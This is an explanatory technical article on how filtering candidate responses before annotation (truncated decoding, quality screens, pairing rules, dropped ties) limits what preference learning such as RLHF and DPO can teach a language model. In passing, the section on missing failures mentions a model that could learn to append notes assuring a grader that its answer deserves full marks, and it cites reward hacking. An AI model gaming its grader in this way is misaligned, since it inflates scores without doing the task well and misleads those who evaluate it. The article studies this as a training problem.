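# How filtering candidate responses before annotation limits preference learning

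## From sampled responses to preference labels

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A developer samples two or more responses to the same prompt, an annotator (a person or a model) says which is better, and training makes responses like the better one more likely. A common reason for using comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

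Pre-filtering is the removal of possible responses before annotators can label their preferences. Decoding settings prevent the model from generating some responses, quality screens delete others, and pairing rules leave out many of the rest. Annotators compare only the responses that remain. Pre-filtering mostly removes bad responses, which developers want because it avoids paying annotators to compare gibberish with real answers. However, the trained model may still be able to generate the removed responses, and the preference labels provide no direct information about them.

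Outsiders know little about how the large developers do this. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The documented cases come mostly from research datasets and a few technical reports.

### One prompt, eight responses

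Suppose a developer gives a model the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" and samples eight candidate responses, which are outputs that could go to an annotator. Together they form the prompt's candidate pool. The eight responses below are invented, but most of the rules that remove them closely resemble rules in published pipelines.

| Candidate response | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| 1. A full, correct explanation: the Earth's year lasts about 365.24 days, so the calendar needs an extra day now and then | Ends as the chosen response in the one surviving pair |
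| 2. The same explanation in slightly different words | Enters no pair, because it is too close to response 1 |
| 3. One correct sentence about keeping the calendar in step with the seasons | Ends as the rejected response in the surviving pair |
| 4. A fluent falsehood: the Earth's spin slows over four years and the extra day makes up the lost time | Enters a pair with response 1, which falls out when the annotators split |
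| 5. A good first line, then "every four years" over and over | Goes at screening, for repetition |
| 6. A correct explanation that stops in mid-sentence | Goes at screening, as incomplete |
| 7. A correct explanation in Spanish | Goes at screening, for the wrong language |
| 8. A correct explanation followed by an insult to the person asking | Goes at screening, as unsafe |

The developer draws the pool at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, the settings that the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives for its pools of four responses. Temperature 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Top-p is a form of truncation sampling, which gives zero probability to the least likely next tokens, so some responses cannot appear in the pool.

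Screening then removes half the pool. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's dataset of about 40,000 human-annotated comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered out tasks whose prompts or responses contained profanity, harmful or illegal content, stereotypes or personal information. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a rule against examples whose top-ranked response contains broken text, repeats itself, or only refuses or greets the user, but that rule selects prompts for later training, not pairs for annotators. Practice differs for answers in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to penalise them, so response 7 could have received a label in their dataset.

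Responses 1 to 4 are left. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a vision-language model, describes filtering responses by edit distance, similarity of meaning and length before human annotation to keep them diverse. A filter like that drops response 2. The developer then pairs response 1 with responses 3 and 4.

In this example, three annotators label each pair on the scale that Wang and colleagues used, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). All three favour the full explanation over the single sentence. They disagree about the pair with the falsehood. One knows some astronomy and gives −1, while the other two find the story about the slowing Earth slightly more interesting and give 1. The average is one third, which rounds to 0, a tie, and Wang and colleagues do not train reward models on ties.

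Eight responses have yielded one preference pair, with the full explanation as chosen and the single sentence as rejected. The judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't cover loops, insults or false astronomy, and the most obvious difference between the two responses is their length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If the developer had paired the falsehood with the single sentence, the falsehood might have been chosen.

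### From labels to a trained policy

The pair joins many thousands of others. In the older route the developer uses them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Fitting means lowering this loss, averaged over all pairs:

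loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, so training pushes the scores apart in the direction of the label. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which is one of several limits on what comparisons can identify. Response 5, the loop, does not appear in this loss. The reward model still gives it a score, because the model is a neural network that returns a number for any text, and that number depends on how training on the labelled pairs has changed the network's shared weights.

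The developer next trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The aim is a high average score without too much movement away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from π₀. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

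This problem has an exact solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives it by setting the derivative for each response to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, which leaves log(π/π₀) equal to r/β plus a constant. Hence

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words, the best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the score.

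Because the formula depends exponentially on reward, a scoring error can outweigh a large difference in probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a failure ten thousand times less often than response 1, the good answer, but the reward model, with no label to correct it, scores the failure 3 points higher. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the failure's odds against response 1 by e⁶, about 400, leaving it some 25 times less likely. At β = 0.25, the factor is e¹², about 163,000, and the failure becomes 16 times more likely than response 1. Real training only approximates this solution, and a response with probability exactly zero under π₀ would stay at zero. But as Zhao points out, neural language models usually give every token some probability, so even extremely unlikely sequences can remain possible.

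Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

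loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the fixed reference policy, and β and σ are as before. Each update pushes π towards giving y⁺ a higher probability and y⁻ a lower one, relative to the reference.

In the original derivation of DPO, a larger β keeps the trained policy nearer the reference policy, because a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to fit a given rate of preference. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger β as a harder push away from the reference. β does multiply each pair's gradient, but the policy still ends nearer the reference when β is larger.

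The loop is also missing from the DPO loss, but training can still change its probability because all the probabilities must sum to one. Lambert notes that DPO training tends to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, the rejected one more, and that some researchers think the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. How much this matters in practice is not well known.

### Four ways to lose a label

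A response may go unlabelled because the model never produced it during data collection. A response with a one-in-a-thousand chance per sample is absent from a pool of eight 99.2% of the time. If it could follow any prompt, it would still appear about 400 times across 100,000 prompts with four samples each, but a failure with a one-in-a-million chance would more likely than not never appear. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) recounts a similar worst-case argument about good responses. If the starting policy is skewed enough, a learner is unlikely to draw the best option even once, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with 1/β.

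Screening, the next step, can remove good responses along with bad ones. Wang and colleagues' safety filter removed whole tasks, so one unsafe response could also eliminate the acceptable response paired with it.

Responses that pass every screen may still be left out of the preference pairs. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, a judge model scored the four candidates, and the developers kept only the highest and the lowest, with at most two rejected responses where scores tied. For helpfulness data, they also required a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2, which removed prompts where every candidate was poor. Those prompts could still have been useful, since Lambert observes that a chosen response need only be better than the alternatives shown, and that models can learn from well-labelled comparisons even when every response is incorrect. The developers also excluded pairs in which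 one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, a rule that would have removed the only surviving pair in the leap-year example.

The last loss happens after annotation, so it is not pre-filtering, but the reward model still misses the response. Wang and colleagues removed a comparison if even one annotator marked "Neither response is valid", or if the three closest annotations were still more than 2 points apart. *ResponseRank* (2025) excludes ties from both training and evaluation, and they make up 26.32% of annotations in its length-filtered version of MultiPref, another human preference dataset. The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), used to audit model answers, separates "Tie" from "Both bad / cannot judge". The distinction is useful because a tie can at least be modelled as two equal scores, while "both bad"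 is an absolute judgement that a model of score differences cannot represent.

It is not clear whether dropping ties does damage. *SoliReward* (2025), on video generation, argues that training only on pairs with a winner can encourage reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. *RENEW* (2026), on models that predict what happens next in small puzzle environments, compared excluding ties with including them and found small differences, with neither choice consistently better. Neither result covers language or the case where annotators reject both responses.

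These steps can shrink a dataset considerably. *TOUMAII* (2026), a preference dataset for tool calls (structured requests from a model to an outside program), began with 9,648,704 candidate pairs, and 46.8% of them remained after cleaning and de-duplication.

### Which failures go missing

A failure region is a set of bad responses of one kind, and different regions lose their labels at different stages. Degenerate text, such as loops, gibberish and cut-off answers, is easy to recognise, so screening removes most of it. Strong models also produce less of it. In *TOUMAII*, the smallest generator's rejected responses mostly had no usable tool call (up to 75%), while those of larger generators shifted towards calls with wrong arguments (up to 50%). A developer who samples only from strong models will therefore have few labels on crude failures, even without screening.

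Extreme content, such as abuse or dangerous instructions, is removed mainly by safety filters. Some developers still include it in preference data through a separate process. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a safety judge that scored responses to a dedicated set of prompts from 1 to 5, so an unsafe answer can become the rejected response in a preference pair.

Rare but coherent failures are harder to keep in the preference data. An assistant might give a plausible but dangerous drug dose once in fifty thousand conversations. The response would be cleanly written, so a screen for broken text would not detect it. Most likely nobody would sample it. If someone did, it might get a middling score because it is fluent and be left out of the preference pairs, or annotators might disagree about it, as they did about the false astronomy.

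Some kinds of answer almost never appear in the model's samples. The model might never end an explanation with a note assuring the grader that the answer deserves full marks, though training against an automated score could lead it to add such notes because they raise the score. Good answers can be missing too. For example, the model may never ask whether the user means the Hebrew calendar, whose leap years add a whole month. These responses are lost at the sampling step, and no later rule for screening, pairing or ties can bring them back. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has no explicit gradient signal to make the good ones more likely.

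A missing label does not always cause harm. The reward model may generalise from other bad responses and score the unseen one low, or the policy may never come close to producing it. The relevant theory concerns coverage, the degree to which labelled data include the responses that the trained policy may later produce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need coverage of the whole range of responses to guarantee the best policy, while reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy needs only partial coverage. But fresh samples help only if they are scored correctly, and the scores may come from a reward model fitted to the same filtered pairs. An unlabelled failure causes harm only if its score, explicit or implied, is too high and training moves the policy far enough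 to produce it.

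## How decoding settings decide which candidates exist

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Developers usually control the decoding rule with two or three numerical settings, which are the earliest stage of pre-filtering.

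### Six possible next words

Suppose a model answering the leap-year question has written "The extra day keeps the calendar in step with the", and only six words can follow, though a real vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens. "Seasons" and "Sun" are ordinary choices, "solar" would lead to "solar year", and "equinoxes" is correct but unusual. "Moon" would make the sentence false, and "toaster" would make it nonsense. The table gives each word's probability in percent, first as the model assigns it and then under six decoding settings. A zero means the word cannot appear.

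| Next word | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 | Floor, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seasons | 50 | 74.9 | 32.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 51.0 |
| Sun | 25 | 18.7 | 23.2 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| solar | 12 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| equinoxes | 7 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Moon | 4 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
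| toaster | 2 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 this squares the probabilities before rescaling, so "seasons" goes from 25 times as likely as "toaster" to 625 times as likely. At T = 2 the ratio shrinks to 5. Temperature only changes how likely each word is, and never reduces a word's probability to zero.

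Truncation does remove words. Top-k keeps the k most likely words and rescales their probabilities. With k = 3, it divides them by 0.87, the total probability of the first three words. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds up probabilities from the most likely word down until the total reaches p. The running total here is 50%, 75%, 87%, 94%, so p = 0.9 keeps four words. Min-p sets its cut-off as a fraction of the top word's probability, here a tenth of 50%, or 5%. A probability floor, known as ε-sampling, uses one fixed cut-off everywhere. The 3% in the table suits a six-word vocabulary, but floors in practice are more often below 0.1%. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) defines all these rules so that the sampler takes the most likely token if only one token or none passes the cut-off.

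The rules differ most when the distribution is very peaked or very flat. After "A leap year has 366", the word "days" might have 97% of the probability. Top-k with k = 3 would still keep two poor alternatives, while top-p at 0.9 would keep only "days". If the next word is a person's name and a thousand names are equally likely, top-k with k = 50 discards 950 of them, top-p at 0.9 discards 100, and min-p discards none.

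Which words survive also depends on whether temperature or truncation is applied first. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), the Transformers library applies temperature first by default, while llama.cpp, another program for running models, truncates first. With temperature 0.5 applied first, "seasons" and "Sun" together hold 93.6% of the probability, so top-p at 0.9 drops everything else. With temperature 2 applied first, it takes five words to reach 90%, and the false "Moon" can be sampled. If truncation comes first, the same four words survive at any temperature.

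### Why developers truncate

Developers took up truncation to get better prose. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, after comparing ways of generating text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they sampled from the full vocabulary, the story turned into gibberish about Bolivian cattle. They blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold too much of the probability. If such tokens hold 5% of the probability at every step, a 200-token response will contain about ten of them, and each becomes part of the context for later tokens.

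*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) describes a later interpretation by Hewitt and colleagues, who called truncation "desmoothing". On this view, the model gives some probability to words that nobody would write, and truncation is meant to keep only the words that belong to the underlying distribution, before smoothing.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theorem in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Suppose the model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. If writers never use a particular token in this context, its true probability is zero and the other tokens' true probabilities sum to one. The model must then give those other tokens a total of at least e^(−δ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the unused token. A floor at that level therefore removes every token that writers never use. With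 δ = 0.05, the floor is 4.9%, which would remove "Moon" and "toaster" from the table.

The guarantee concerns what people write, which is not always true or harmless. If many people believe that leap days have to do with the Moon, then "Moon" has a true probability above zero, and the theorem gives no reason to exclude it. Thresholds also discard good tokens. As Finlayson and colleagues point out, if a model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can drop the bad token and keep the good one. Their more selective method, which uses the structure of the model's output layer, did better than thresholds in pilot tests of near-deterministic generation.

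Truncation can make repetition loops worse. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition. If the next word of a loop has reached 96%, a sampler with the full vocabulary has a 4% chance of leaving the loop at each such step, so it escapes after about 25 steps on average. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep only the looping word, which locks that position because no other word can be chosen. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* proves that a position locks under top-p exactly when the looping token's probability is at least p, and that temperature alone never locks one. Applying top-k first makes locking easier, because rescaling raises the looping word's share. If the word has 92% and the top k tokens together hold 96%, its share becomes 95.8%, and the position locks at 0.95. A developer who truncates will therefore see less gibberish in the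 candidate pool but may see more loops that run to the length limit, and will then depend on screening to remove them.

### How much human writing falls outside the limits

Truncation also excludes some good text. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. They ran 5,261 human-written texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news) through five open models and checked at each position whether the human's chosen token would have survived truncation. Top-k with k = 10 excluded 18.1% of human-chosen tokens, and top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.0%. Top-p at 0.95, the setting in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, excluded 3.9%.

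A second analysis of the same texts, with slightly higher figures, compared these rules with probability floors:

| Rule | Probability kept | Average number of tokens kept | Human-chosen tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k at 10 | 0.82 | 10 | 18.8% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 0.92 | 86 | 8.8% |
| Top-k at 50 | 0.92 | 50 | 8.1% |
| Floor that varies with the spread of the distribution (η), 0.09% | 0.95 | 89 | 5.3% |
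| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.96 | 211 | 4.7% |
| Fixed floor (ε), 0.03% | 0.96 | 91 | 4.2% |

The fixed floor keeps about as many tokens as top-p at 0.9 but excludes less than half as much human writing. It keeps few tokens where the model is confident and many where it isn't, whereas top-p cuts some words even from a long list of equally good ones. Still, the best floor excludes about 4% of human choices, and the study did not test the quality of text generated with floors.

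The excluded tokens are often the ones that carry meaning. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42.4% of tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12.0% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". A candidate pool drawn this way tends to lack specific vocabulary, so annotators cannot reward a well-chosen unusual word or penalise a badly chosen one.

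These rates describe how models predict human prose. They don't directly measure how many bad responses truncation removes, and the study included no preference data. However, the share of human tokens excluded closely follows the share of probability that the rule cuts off, and the probability cut off also determines how often an untruncated sampler picks a token outside the kept set.

### From tokens to whole responses

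A small loss at each token compounds over a response. Suppose a truncation rule keeps 0.92 of the probability at every step, as top-p at 0.9 does on average in the table. A sampler with the full vocabulary then picks a kept token with probability 0.92 each time, and stays inside the kept set for a whole 200-token response with probability

0.92^200 ≈ 0.00000006

or about 6 in 100 million. At 0.99 per step the figure is 13%, and at 0.999 it is 82%.

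This calculation treats the tokens as independent, each with the same chance of falling outside. In real text, that chance varies. If decoding kept all the probability at every step for half of the responses and 0.84 for the other half, the average would still be 0.92, but half of the responses would stay inside. Garcés Arias and colleagues also warn that exclusions can depend on one another and that token rates alone do not determine how many passages are reachable. Top-p guarantees a minimum even without independence. At p = 0.95, it always keeps at least 0.95 of the probability at each step, so the chance of staying inside for 200 tokens is at least 1 in 29,000.

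Chat models usually have more peaked token distributions than the models in that study. Li and colleagues describe modern post-trained models as overconfident, with so few plausible options at most steps that only a few tokens survive truncation. When a chat model gives a factual answer, the probability that a sampled token would survive truncation is probably closer to 0.99 or 0.999 per step than to 0.92. Even at 0.99, 87% of untruncated 200-token responses contain at least one token that truncation would have ruled out.

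Excluding most of those tokens does no harm. A strict rule may exclude "equinoxes" where "seasons" is more likely, and although either word could give a good answer, a close paraphrase remains available. The loss matters when a single token determines what kind of response the model gives. Suppose that, after "The usual dose is", a model gives "5" a probability of 97%, "10" a probability of 2.9% and "50" a probability of 0.1%, and that 50 milligrams would be dangerous. Sampling from the full vocabulary produces the dangerous dose once in a thousand attempts on average. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only "5", because its probability already exceeds the threshold, so the candidate pool will contain no overdose however many responses the developer samples.

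By contrast, a false statement passes all of these rules if the model assigns each of its tokens a high enough probability. Truncation removes a response if any one of its tokens is improbable enough, regardless of how harmful the whole response is. A response can also be very rare without containing a rare token. If producing it takes twenty successive choices between two equally likely tokens, it appears about once in a million samples, yet no ordinary truncation rule would remove either token at any step.

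### Counting one-in-a-million failures

Failures that survive truncation still have to turn up. With four candidates for each of 100,000 prompts, a developer draws 400,000 responses and should expect 0.4 cases of a one-in-a-million failure. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^400,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the failure, the developer would need about 3 million responses, or 750,000 prompts with four candidates each. A service that used the same model and decoding settings to produce ten million responses a day would show the failure to about ten users daily.

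The count assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, but the risk is often concentrated in certain kinds of prompts. If a one-in-a-million failure happens only with questions about drug doses, which make up one prompt in a thousand, then it happens once in a thousand answers to those questions. Three thousand responses to dosage questions would then give the same 95% chance of seeing the failure as 3 million responses to general ones. If the prompt set contains no dosage questions, no number of candidates will reveal the failure.

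Extra sampling also cannot produce a failure when truncation has removed a token that the failure requires. The developer can loosen the truncation or, if the software applies temperature first, raise the temperature. Either change brings in unwanted text along with the failures of interest. In the table, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 more than doubles the probability of "Moon" but more than triples that of "toaster", because the probabilities of the least likely words increase by the largest factor. Temperature also affects which responses become the rejected half of a pair.

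### When candidates and rollouts follow different rules

When training with reinforcement learning, a developer samples responses twice, first to get candidates for annotators and later to get new responses from the policy, called rollouts, for the reward model to score. The two rounds can use different decoding settings.

Suppose the developer samples candidates at top-p 0.95 but samples rollouts from the full vocabulary. The dangerous dose could not appear among the candidates, but it appears in one of every thousand rollouts that answer that question. The reward model has to score those answers without having seen a labelled response that contains the error. It may well give them low scores because of what it learned from other medical errors. But if its scores depend more on fluency and tone, the answer with "50" will score about as well as the answer with "5", and training will not discourage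 the dangerous dose.

Public documents give little idea of how often developers combine truncated candidates with untruncated rollouts. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveys 123 technical reports and public recipes, along with the main training frameworks, and counts a related mismatch within reinforcement learning. In this mismatch, the sampler truncates the rollouts, but the training code computes probabilities over the full vocabulary. Of the 55 entries that disclose their training sampler, 7 leave the mismatch uncorrected. It often comes from framework defaults or settings inherited with a model, so developers may not know they have it.

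In the table of six words, the sampler picks "equinoxes" with probability 7.4% under top-p at 0.9, but the training code computes 7%. Many reinforcement learning methods correct for changes in the policy since the rollout using the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the sampler's. Here that ratio is 0.94 for every kept word before the policy has changed. Multiplied over 200 tokens, the ratio falls to about 4 in a million. The correction cannot work for "Moon" because the sampler's probability is zero.

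Uncorrected truncation can greatly increase a policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* reports that after 300 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an entropy of 3.63 with uncorrected truncation, 0.69 without truncation and 0.54 with truncation and a correction. The evidence is thin because each setting had only one run. Such an increase would matter for preference learning because a policy that spreads its probability more widely puts more of it on words that truncated candidates never contained.

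The simplest remedy is to stop truncating rollouts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, set top-p to 1.0 and switched top-k off, so that every token the policy can produce has a non-zero probability under the sampler, as the correction requires. This also widens the gap between rollouts and labelled candidates, unless the developer also sampled the candidates from the full vocabulary.

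The second remedy keeps the truncation and repeats it in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, calls this "Keep Sampling Mask". The sampler records which tokens it allowed at each step, and the training code then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. In the example above, the sampler and the training code would both give "equinoxes" 7.4%, and the ratio would start at one. DeepSeek truncates to avoid sampling extremely improbable tokens, which training would then use as targets. The report says that top-p combined with the mask preserved language consistency during training. It discusses the correction ratio and the quality of rollouts, but not whether annotators or reward models had seen similar responses.

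Restricting the vocabulary during training goes back at least to *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which limited the policy to a top-p vocabulary taken from a periodically updated copy of itself. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) prune far more lightly in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*. Their starting point is that the fast software that generates rollouts and the more precise software that trains the policy compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. They prove that the bound on this error, in log-probability, is proportional to 1 − p for a token of probability p, so the bound is largest for improbable tokens. They therefore remove any token less than about 2.3 millionths as likely as the most likely token, during both sampling and training.

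With Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model trained on mathematics problems, training collapsed early under the unmodified method but stayed stable with pruning. The best combination, pruning plus another correction, beat the unmodified method's peak score on a competition mathematics benchmark by 26.55%. Li and colleagues also show that pruning changes the expected reward by at most R · T · (1 − Z), where R is the largest possible reward, T is the number of tokens and Z is the smallest share of probability kept at any step. For 200 tokens, this bound is 0.02% of the largest reward if Z is 0.999999. If Z is 0.92, the bound is 16 times the largest reward, which is too large to be a useful limit.

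Pruning this light does little about unlabelled failures, because the model could still produce all six words in the table, including "toaster", and the one-in-a-thousand dose. To keep rollouts close to what annotators saw, a developer would have to use roughly the same truncation in both rounds. Even then, the rollouts would stay close only at the start of training, because training changes the probabilities and a token that was too unlikely to appear among the candidates can later rise above the cut-off.

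Masking also leaves the removed tokens without a direct training signal. Their probabilities can shift through the network's shared weights, but the final policy may still give "50" a probability of one in a thousand. Whether users see it depends on the decoding settings in deployment. NVIDIA recommends temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for running DeepSeek-V3.2 locally, but anyone with the weights can set top-p to 1.0 and make the whole vocabulary reachable.

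## When all candidates resemble one another

A model can sample from its full vocabulary and still produce four candidates that differ only in wording. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model nearly always writes the secular reply, annotators will compare four versions of it, and their choices won't show who wanted a religious one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce the most direct test of how the choice of candidates limits preference learning.

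### A survey of 15,000 people

YouGov, a polling company, recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" or a request for a funny wedding toast, and picked a favourite from four answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote all the answers. One of each four was its default answer, and the researchers chose the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced.

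For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (diversity, tolerance, a say in decisions). A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced choice 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression choice 1. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score on it.

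In every country, the averages clustered around the middle but spread widely in all directions, and the countries hardly differed. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

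The 41% figure is rough because the survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Each respondent saw about seven prompts per dimension, so the average American score is based on fewer than three choices, and someone choosing at random could easily score near 0 or 1. A model's score is averaged over about 21 prompts per dimension and is much less noisy.

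The default answers also show how the options in a survey shape the preferences it measures. Most of them expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often chose between two answers of that kind and one of the opposite kind. When Zhang and colleagues put the default choices back into the analysis, the results shifted towards self-expression. Survey researchers have long studied such effects, for example by adding a middle option to a question. A preference dataset is also a survey, but a language model usually writes the options, and nobody checks whether they include the answers people might want.

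### Four candidates with the same values

Annotators usually see at most four responses to a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often a set of four contained at least one response of each kind. When they sampled the four independently at temperature 1, only 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival response, averaged across models.

Drawing more samples would be a slow remedy. If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional response, 15% of sets containing one would mean that about 4% of individual responses were traditional. A developer would then need 23 samples per prompt to find one 60% of the time. Some prompts invite traditional answers more than others, so the actual number is higher.

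Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses by asking the model to write all four together and telling it that they should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a survival response rose to 53%, although the instruction named neither dimension. They call this method negatively-correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

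In one example, GPT-4o wrote four independent replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and all of them began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for four diverse replies, it offered to chat in one, suggested spending just five minutes on the task in another, and wrote in a third that life isn't all about productivity.

The exact percentages depend on the judge, GPT-4o, which was right about traditional values 80% of the time and survival values 89% of the time on hand-labelled English answers. A 4% rate of traditional responses is well below the judge's 20% error rate for those values, so some of the 15% may be mistakes. But the same judge scored both kinds of set, and its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the difference between 15% and 60%.

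### Why a higher temperature did not help reliably

Zhang and colleagues also sampled at lower temperatures and found that variety in values did not rise steadily with temperature. Temperature acts on one token at a time, and most token changes affect only the wording. For example, "Of course!" may become "Sure!", but the reply still offers a chat.

The model may also assign so much probability to one option that no practical temperature produces another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. In some of their tests, the leading option was ahead by 14 in log-probability, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. Sampling at temperature T divides that lead by T. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a lead of 0.85, so reaching them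 would take a temperature near 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, where the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

The same model could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of examples in a single call, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably explains why negatively correlated sampling works. A model writing its second answer has the first in its context and can make the second different, whereas independent calls lack that context and produce the same answer. However, the tests used simple labelled options, not values expressed in prose.

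Preference training seems to add to the problem. Jang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-2 through its training and found that the sampling error grew at each stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A developer who draws candidates from a preference-trained model therefore starts with a narrower pool. But this narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models are too diverse.

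Zhang and colleagues did not sample above temperature 1. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled responses to 100 open-ended prompts at temperature 2 with min-p at 0.1. They represented the meaning of each response as a vector and measured similarity by comparing the vectors' directions, with 1 as the maximum. Even at that temperature, 61.2% of response pairs scored above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

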